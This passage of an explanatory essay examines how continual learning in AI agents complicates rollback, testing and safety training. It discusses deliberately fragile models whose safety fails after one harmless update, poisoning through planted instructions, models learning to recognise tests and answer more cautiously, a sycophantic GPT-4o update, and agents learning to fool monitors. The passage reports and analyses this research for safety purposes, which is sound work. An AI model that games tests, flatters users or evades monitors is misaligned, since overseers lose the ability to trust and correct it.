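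Irregular concludes that companies need to control whether an agent may change the model at all, and to test and approve any new model, because training a model and releasing one can each be legitimate work even if nobody authorized doing both together. Removing the training software may not be enough, since the model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* needed no training to change itself. The most important permission is therefore write access to the weights.

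### One update reaches every instance

Unlike a harmful note, which affects only the agents that read it, a change to the shared weights affects every instance that loads it, including those that never visited the attacker's page and those that review or monitor other instances.

When a weight update introduces a problem, a single release takes the affected share of agents from zero to all of them. The formulas for infections that spread by contact don't apply, because there are no contacts to reduce and no slow early phase in which to catch the problem. Resetting every agent at the same moment can end an infection that travels in messages, but here it would only load the same changed weights into all of them again.

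Developers may well choose this arrangement anyway. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents which learn on the job will share a memory or even the same weight updates, because learning separately is inefficient. The essay treats shared updates as a direct way for misaligned aims to spread, the risk Mallen describes. Giving each customer a separate add-on would stop a bad update from spreading to other customers but, like separate memories, would stop useful lessons from spreading too.

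Sharing weights does make the repair simpler, because restoring one checkpoint corrects every instance at once. This works only if nobody overlooks a copy, and OpenAI overlooked one when it shut down its research models.

### The last tested checkpoint grows old

If a model's weights are frozen, the tested version is the one in use, so returning to it loses nothing. A model that keeps learning moves away from its tested version every day. Suppose each day of learning raises the value of an agent's work by 0.1% of its original level. Going back 30 days would then lower that value by 3% of the original level, and going back 180 days would lower it by 18%, until the model relearned what it had lost. The team would impose this loss on every customer at once, possibly to remove a fault that only a few had noticed. An operator who readily restarts sessions may therefore hesitate to roll back the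 weights.

Testing also takes longer than updating. If a thorough safety review takes two weeks and a new checkpoint comes out every five hours, the developer will have 67 newer ones by the time the review ends. After an incident, the developer could restore the reviewed checkpoint and lose at least two weeks of learning, or restore a recent one that has passed only quick tests.

Replaying old data may not recover the learning lost when a model is reset to earlier weights. Cursor's method relies on users' reactions to the current model's own output. Once the weights change, the earlier reactions belong to a different model, and training on them is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor restored its weights from a month ago, its logs would contain reactions to versions it no longer used, so it would have to deploy the old version again and collect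 new reactions.

The developer must also work out how far to roll back the weights and whether doing so would help. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects incidents to become harder to explain, since the cause could be the original training, something the model learned during deployment, or both.

### Release tests go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how learning from users can make a model's test results outdated without any attack. CodeBot refuses to write malware when testers examine it. After release, some users push back on its refusals, for example by saying they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. If the model learns from what satisfies users, it learns that people who push back usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. It also learns about software exploits from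 security researchers who discuss them for work. After six months, the report on CodeBot's refusals and abilities is out of date.

Chan notes that current evaluations cost too much to run continually, which makes it hard to repeat the same tests after each update. The burden depends on how many models there are, how often they change and by how much. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model and updates it every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Cheaper checks, such as classifiers that screen a model's output while it works, would keep running however the weights changed. Chan expects them to help but not to be sufficient.

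Repeated testing can also make the tests less reliable, because a model that learns from everything it does can learn from being tested. Chan warns that such a model may come to fit the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a model that learns to recognize formal, systematic questions and answers them more cautiously than ordinary users' questions. A developer could keep the test out of the training data by testing a copy and discarding it, but the model could still learn what tests look like from other sources.

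Cursor tests every version for significant regressions before release, including on its own coding benchmark, CursorBench. Jackson and colleagues report that they used monitoring to catch the habit of asking questions, so the tests before release had presumably missed it. They argue that live users make cheating harder to hide, because people trying to get work done will notice when a model isn't helping. That is plausible for unwanted questions, but less reassuring for faults that users like, such as fewer refusals, or can't see, such as a leaked secret.

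### A model can pass every test and fail after one update

Testing each version thoroughly would still leave a gap, because a test measures how a model behaves now, and a learning model will change. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that examining a model's answers can't close that gap.

The definitions start from a list of forbidden answers, such as instructions for making a bomb. A model is aligned if it never gives any of them. It is robustly aligned, with respect to a batch of training data, if it still gives none of them after one training step of any size on that batch. The theorem is that, under mild conditions, being aligned never guarantees being robustly aligned. No black-box test, meaning one that sees only questions and answers, can tell whether a model is robustly aligned, even with unlimited questions. This is true for any list of forbidden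 answers and any batch of data, however harmless.

Two versions of a model can behave identically and still respond very differently to the same training. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by two weights, which are both 1 in version A and are 10 and 0.1 in version B. Both pairs multiply to 1, so the versions give the same output for every input, and no test of their answers could distinguish them. If each is then trained for one step, with a step size of 0.1, on an example in which an input of 1 should give 1.1, version A's output for that input moves from 1 to 1.02, while version B's moves from 1 to 2.00. This happens because training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and the size of that effect depends on the other weight.

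The proof does the same thing with whole layers of a network. It multiplies one layer by a grid of numbers and the next by the grid's inverse, so the two cancel and the network's answers don't change. The grid is chosen so that the first training step produces a particular forbidden answer. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden this way can grow in proportion to the model's number of spare weights.

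Bakman and colleagues then built such models from two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each both to behave well initially and to behave badly after one update on 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They did this for three behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering honestly, and not revealing facts about invented people that a model was supposed to have forgotten. The table gives scores before and after the update.

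| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Correct answers to trivia questions | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 100% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 12.5% → 15.0% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0% → 100% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral refused harmful requests more often than the original and revealed fewer private facts, so a company choosing between them on those test results would have picked the fragile one.

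A fairly broad range of updates triggered the failure, but not all did. Other examples from Alpaca worked about as well on Llama. The fragile Llama gave safe replies 22.3% of the time after an update on examples from a different instruction set, Dolly, and 92.3% of the time after an update on school maths problems, which left it almost unaffected. When Bakman and colleagues made the training step ten times smaller, they could no longer build a model that passed the tests first and failed afterwards. In a separate experiment, they trained LoRA add-ons of different ranks to hide random sequences until an update. The number of sequences an add-on could hide rose roughly in line with its rank, from 2 to 16, so limiting an add-on's size reduces what it can hide but doesn't eliminate it.

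Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose, and they don't claim that ordinary training commonly does the same. The original models barely changed after the same update. The theorem shows that fragile models exist and that tests of their answers can't rule them out, but it doesn't estimate how common they are. The experimental results are slightly weaker than the proof, because the fragile language models weren't identical to the originals and a broader test might have exposed them. Milder fragility may arise unintentionally. Earlier research they review found that training a model too hard on as few as ten harmless examples can break its refusals.

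An attacker who planted such a fault is the more immediate worry for a team that downloads an open model and lets it learn. The model would pass the team's tests, and the team's own harmless training would then trigger the fault. The team might blame its data, restore the checkpoint and retrain, triggering the fault again.

A reset gives less assurance for an agent that learns in its weights, because a good test result on the restored checkpoint applies only until the next update. To find out how the checkpoint behaves after it learns, the team would need to train a copy on the kind of data it will encounter and test that copy too, or examine the weights. Neither method would cover every future update.

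### Safety measures no longer come last

Today a developer teaches a model its skills, adjusts its behaviour and tests the result, and nothing changes the weights afterwards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage of safety work. The developer can also remove training exercises that reward bad behaviour and add ones that teach good behaviour. A model that learns on the job keeps training after this, in whatever situations its users put it in, with the aim of doing the job well.

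Some jobs reward the wrong things. The essay compares an agent trained on such a job to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or to salespeople who get better at manipulating others. In one project it cites, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Most jobs wouldn't teach anything so dubious, and the essay expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make a model's character harder to override. It suggests that a developer could add a little of that training before each daily release. Safety training would then again be the last step, though enough of its effect would have to last until the next release.

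Developers also leave dangerous material, such as details useful for making weapons, out of the text a model first learns from. The essay calls this the strongest current defence against people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes, citing O'Brien and colleagues. An agent whose weights change as it reads could acquire the missing knowledge after release. A company that sells fine-tuning can screen a customer's whole dataset before training on it, but someone who feeds an agent one harmless-looking piece at a time is much harder to catch. If the agent stores what it learns in notes instead, a filter can at least check what it has kept.

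Fast learning can also help with safety. If an agent misbehaves in a situation that nobody foresaw, the developer could train it to handle that situation and release the correction within hours, as Cursor's cycle would allow. According to the essay, this would probably be more robust than adding another line to the standing instructions, but it is unclear whether methods that teach skills quickly will teach values as well.

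For these reasons, the essay considers it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will offer the public agents whose updates are unbounded and unreadable, especially if agents with readable notes can do most office work. It expects open models with such updates to appear once continual learning is widespread, and competition could then push companies to follow. Otherwise, companies may keep these agents for internal use and for trusted partners with very hard research problems, and release tested snapshots to everyone else. A reset could then return the public's models to a tested state, but the agents that are hardest to reset would be working inside the companies that build them.

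## Can learning in the weights be undone?

A developer can undo learning in the weights by loading a checkpoint from before the bad lesson, if it kept one. This also removes every useful lesson the model learned after that checkpoint. How much is lost depends on how late somebody notices the problem and whether the developer can teach the useful lessons again. Several other methods are meant to preserve more of the learning, but each has a known way of failing.

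### Fourteen nights of updates

Suppose the payment company trains its model every night on the day's sessions and saves a copy of the weights each time. On night 10 the training rewards sessions that followed a planted instruction, and the model becomes easier to fool. An engineer notices the fault on day 24, before that night's training. By then the model has had 13 more updates, all built on the bad one. If the company restores the copy from night 9, it loses those 13 good updates too.

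At the earlier rate of 0.1% per day of learning, the loss is 1.3%. It persists because a model that keeps learning at the same speed stays 13 days behind until there is little left to learn. Some models learn much faster than this. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), researchers had a small model, Qwen3 4B, attempt planning problems and trained each new version on the attempts that worked. Within five rounds, scores had more than doubled in every area they tested, so resetting to the original model would lose more than half of the final score.

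The company can recover the 13 good updates if it has kept the data. If training on one day's data takes five hours, the length of Cursor's cycle for its coding model, each day of retraining covers 4.8 days of data. New sessions add another day's data in that time, so the backlog shrinks by 3.8 days' worth per day and the model catches up in about three and a half days.

Retraining works only if the data is clean. The logged sessions from day 11 on came from the affected model, so training on them could teach the habit again. Documents and people's corrections are safer to reuse. Users' reactions are not much use because, as Cursor noted, they were responses to a model that no longer exists.

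Keeping all the data may not be necessary. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) describes a way to condense everything a model has trained on into a handful of examples that have nearly the same effect on the weights. The method beat its competitors on average across five text-classification datasets, but classifying text is far simpler than an agent's work. If the company kept updating the condensed examples, the data from night 10 would be mixed in with the rest, so it would also have to save a copy of the examples each night.

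If nobody knows when the bad update happened, the company can test the saved copies. It starts with the middle copy, then tests an earlier one if the fault is there or a later one if it isn't. With 23 possible nights, five tests are enough. But this needs a test that reliably shows the fault, and a slow drift towards fewer refusals can't be traced to a single night. The tests also find the night the fault appeared, and the model may have acquired it earlier. The models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* behaved well until a harmless update set off a hidden weakness.

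Without a reliable test, the company has to guess how far back to go. If the bad update is equally likely to have come on any of the 23 nights, going back a week has only a 7/23, or 30%, chance of removing it. To be 95% confident of removing it, the company has to go back to the copy from night 1.

| What the company knows | Copy it restores | Good updates lost |
|---|---|---|
| The night, but it can't reuse later data | Night 9 | 13 |
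| The night, and it has clean later data | Night 9 | None, after three or four days of retraining |
| Not the night, but it has a reliable test | Night 9, after at most five tests | 13 |
| Neither the night nor a test | The starting version | 22 |

### OpenAI withdraws an update

The best-known rollback of a deployed model was a much easier case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users widely reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

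According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and paying users later on Tuesday.

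The cause was training on users' reactions. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI could return to the previous version, which was known to be good, and the model had learned nothing from users since the release. The rollback therefore removed only the improvements in that one update. If GPT-4o had been learning on Cursor's five-hour schedule, about 19 more updates would have followed by Monday, all trained on reactions to a flattering model. Rolling back the weights also would not have changed the memories ChatGPT had saved for users during those days. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, though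 it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### A frozen base with a removable add-on

A company can leave the tested weights alone and put all later learning into a LoRA add-on, the small extra set of numbers described earlier. Removing the add-on then restores the tested model exactly. Nightly copies of the add-on also take little space. In the earlier example, the add-on held about 0.4% as many numbers as the grid it modified, so 23 nightly copies take up about 9% of the space of one full copy of that grid.

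Removing the add-on resets the model exactly, but the company can't undo only the bad nights this way, because a single add-on mixes them with the good ones, just as full weights do. A separate add-on for each night doesn't solve this if each night's training builds on the last. Suppose night 10's training doubles an output that should be 1, and night 11's training halves it again. Removing only night 10's add-on leaves an output of 0.5. Add-ons trained separately on the frozen base can be removed one at a time, but none benefits from what the others learned, and they may clash when the company loads several together.

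Faster ways of producing add-ons may make learning easier to undo. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a March 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, points to work by the company Sakana AI on generating an add-on directly from a document, without the usual slow training. A company that kept its documents could discard a poisoned one and generate new add-ons from the rest.

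An add-on can still do a lot of damage before anybody removes it. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed that a LoRA add-on could cheaply undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights. The base stayed intact, but that doesn't protect anyone who uses it with the add-on.

### Holding an update until it passes a check

A developer can block bad updates instead of removing them afterwards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests letting an agent learn from an output only after a monitor has approved it, and predicts little loss of performance. However, the agent must not learn from the monitor's scores, because it would then in effect be training to get past the monitor.

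Cursor checks later, testing each new version before release. OpenAI's update passed a longer review, which included automated tests, hands-on sessions with experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those that decided releases measured sycophancy. The users in the trial liked the model, which is poor evidence against sycophancy because a sycophantic model has learned to please its users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

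When updates are more frequent, more bad ones get past the check. Suppose one update in 100 is bad and the check catches 90% of the bad ones. A company that releases one update a week would let a bad one through about once in 19 years, while a company that releases one every five hours would let through nearly two a year.

The check also needs to compare each version with the starting version. If it compares each version only with the one before and allows a drop of half a point, the model can lose 11.5 points over 23 updates without ever failing. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a test of updates to the planning software in self-driving cars, compares each update with the starting version. None of the three earlier driving tests it reviews did this or counted how many individual cases had got worse.

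A list of tests cannot cover every side effect either. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues mention a model that began to bring up goblins more often after training rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. They consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every update when it also adapts to each user separately. They propose running copies through long simulated deployments before release, pausing the learning at intervals to test them, and using the results to train a monitor that predicts how a real instance will change. If the predictions became unreliable, a circuit-breaker would pause the learning or roll it back.

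Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two ways this could fail. Tiny differences in experience might grow until prediction is hopeless, as with long-range weather forecasts. The simulated runs might also all settle into good behaviour while some rare series of inputs leads elsewhere. A single bad run would prove that such a series exists, but even many good runs couldn't rule it out. How serious this is for real systems is an open question, and they want evaluators to start measuring it on agents that learn through notes.

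### Repeating the safety training every day

If ordinary learning weakens a model's safety training, a developer could add more before each release. Even harmless data can have this effect, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats as a property of fine-tuning itself. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) calls it impractical to repeat all of the safety training for every correction. It describes an approach that needs fewer resources, in which each update serves current preferences but is penalised for moving the model away from behaviour the developer has already approved. A weak penalty lets the model drift, and a strong one stops it from learning, including from corrections.

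Whether daily safety training is enough depends on how much of the damage it repairs. Suppose each day's learning lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by 2 percentage points, and each night's safety training closes a share r of the gap to the original rate. Over time, the gap left after each night's training settles at 2(1 − r)/r points. If the training closes half of the gap each night, the refusal rate settles 2 points below its original level. If it closes a tenth, the refusal rate settles 18 points below.

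*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training each day. No developer seems to have published results from this, and Jackson and colleagues mention none at Cursor.

Byrnes doubts that character training would work for long. Byrnes thinks it relies on a pattern in human writing, where people who promise to be honest usually are. If people in every book promised honesty and then lied, the same training would teach a model to lie. As the weights move away from what the model learned from human text, there is less reason to expect the training to have its usual effect. A separate, unchanging AI judge could score the model instead, but a model trained hard on those scores would learn to fool the judge, and gentle training might be too weak to correct the model.

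This argument is about very large amounts of learning, so it gives little reason to doubt that a daily dose could help a coding agent that picks up a few habits a month.

### Limits on how far the weights can move

A mathematical limit would be stronger than a test, because it would cover updates nobody has made yet. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a permitted range for each weight, so that every combination of values within the ranges meets a chosen requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. Training can then use any data and any method, as long as the developer moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge.

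To find the ranges, the method calculates the lowest and highest output that any permitted combination could give on each test example. It widens the ranges as far as it can while the worst case still passes.

The toy model from *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, with weights of 1 and 1 in version A and 10 and 0.1 in version B, shows what this adds. Suppose its output for an input of 1 must stay between 0.8 and 1.2. In version A, each weight can move by 0.09 in either direction, since 0.91 × 0.91 is 0.83 and 1.09 × 1.09 is 1.19. In version B, each can move by only about 0.019. The two versions give the same output for every input, but the narrower range shows that version B is fragile. Keeping the weights within that range also limits the damage from training. The training step that raised version B's output to 2.00 raised its second weight from 0.1 to 0.2. With the limit, that weight would stop at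 0.119 and the output at 1.19.

The guarantee depends on a sample of test examples, so the developer needs a safety margin. For 95% confidence with 1,000 examples, the worst-case accuracy on the sample must exceed the promised level by about 3.9 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 1.2 points.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. On larger systems they trained only the last layer, such as one that classifies hate speech from the frozen output of a language model. The updated models usually did about as well on new tasks as models trained with ordinary methods for reducing forgetting, and the guarantees on the old tasks were high enough to be useful.

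The difficulty is leaving room to learn. In one experiment with digits, accuracy on the next task was 0.20, because the widest ranges belonged to weights that didn't matter. Accuracy rose to as much as 0.73 when the researchers used a little data from the next task to decide which weights to leave free, though results varied a lot between runs. This approach would be hard for a company to use, because it rarely knows what its agent will need to learn next.

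The calculated bounds also get looser as networks get deeper and wider, so in a large model the weights in the early layers could hardly change. Each added requirement narrows the allowed ranges further. The guarantee covers only behaviour that someone has specified and measured, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy on one task would not stop the model from becoming more willing to install a package from an unknown source.

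### Training the lesson out again

The company could also keep the weights from day 23 and train against the bad lesson. It would use the sessions from night 10 to make that behaviour less likely, and mix in ordinary examples to preserve the other skills. This would keep the 13 good updates, and it is the only one of these methods that doesn't require a saved old copy.

Undoing a habit learned in the weights requires knowing what to remove. The company may have the sessions that taught the habit, but it can't list every situation in which the habit now shows up. Success is also hard to confirm, because a model can stop giving an answer without losing the underlying knowledge. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* describes models that revealed supposedly forgotten facts after one harmless update. Those models are an extreme case that researchers built on purpose, but a company should still train a copy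 of its repaired model on a normal day's data and test it again before relying on the repair.

### Would notes be enough?

A company whose agents learned only through text would have no learning in the weights to undo. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post by HunterJay, argues that text is enough for most jobs. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories, which stay in its context, and detailed documentation, which it looks up when needed. HunterJay assumes a context of a million tokens, with half reserved for the current task. An agent that does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens from each would fill the other half in 50 days. By then a new model may be out, which can condense the notes and carry on.

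Developers can also train models to take better notes by scoring how well a fresh instance does with them and penalizing length. HunterJay had not tested this, and thinks current notes are weak because models are poor at judging what a fresh copy of themselves won't know. Another argument for text is that learning stored in one model's weights doesn't carry over to its successor. Separate weights for each customer also make it harder to save money by processing many customers' requests together.

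The notes have to be selective because raw experience takes up far more room. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens of screenshots cover at most half an hour of computer work, and that eight months would take about 10 billion tokens. If text and audio are enough to record the work, several months might fit into 40 million tokens.

Byrnes's objection concerns a different kind of work, the open-ended discovery that humanity has done since 30,000 BC, with new fields building on other new fields. Byrnes thinks language models can't do this at all, but that if they could, their weights would have to change.

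The argument rests on a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't go beyond the books. The concepts depend on each other, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A model works through its context in a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token, and Byrnes thinks there are too few of them to build up all those concepts from nothing. Notes don't help, because the unchanged weights have to process them just like the textbooks, whereas weeks of studying the same books change a student's brain.

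A commenter replied that writing gets around the limit on layers. The model can work out one idea, write it down in a form that suits how it reads, and start the next step from there, and training could improve this skill. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought that continued scaling might be enough, and that automating AI research may not need learning this deep anyway, because models already know the relevant fields. Byrnes answered that no explanation, however good, could teach eigenvectors to such a model in one pass.

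Nobody had run the experiment when they had this exchange, and models have improved a great deal since. The dispute hardly matters for most office work. The payment agent has to learn about one company's code, and its training already covered the fields it relies on. The case for notes therefore looks strong, and a company that uses them can keep the weights frozen and reset the agent exactly. If Byrnes is right about discovery, the pressure to change weights will be greatest in research, where the results may be hardest for people to check.

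Developers who prefer readable, limited updates may give them up to compete with open-weight models before the debate is resolved. Limits are also hard to impose on a model that anybody can download. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could let customers train a model within certified ranges. That works when the publisher runs the training, but anybody with a copy of the weights can ignore the ranges.

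### Rules for systems that keep learning

Existing rules on learning after approval mostly rely on companies to plan for it. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must pass an assessment before it goes on the market and again after any substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider settled them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The Act also requires providers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased output shapes what it learns next.

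The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues hope certified ranges could supply the evidence that such updates are safe.

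A plan of this kind suits a program that reads X-rays, which does one job and has a measurable error rate. It is much harder to write one for an agent meant to learn things nobody foresaw. The payment company's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk under the EU's rules, so the company could train it every night without asking anyone for approval.
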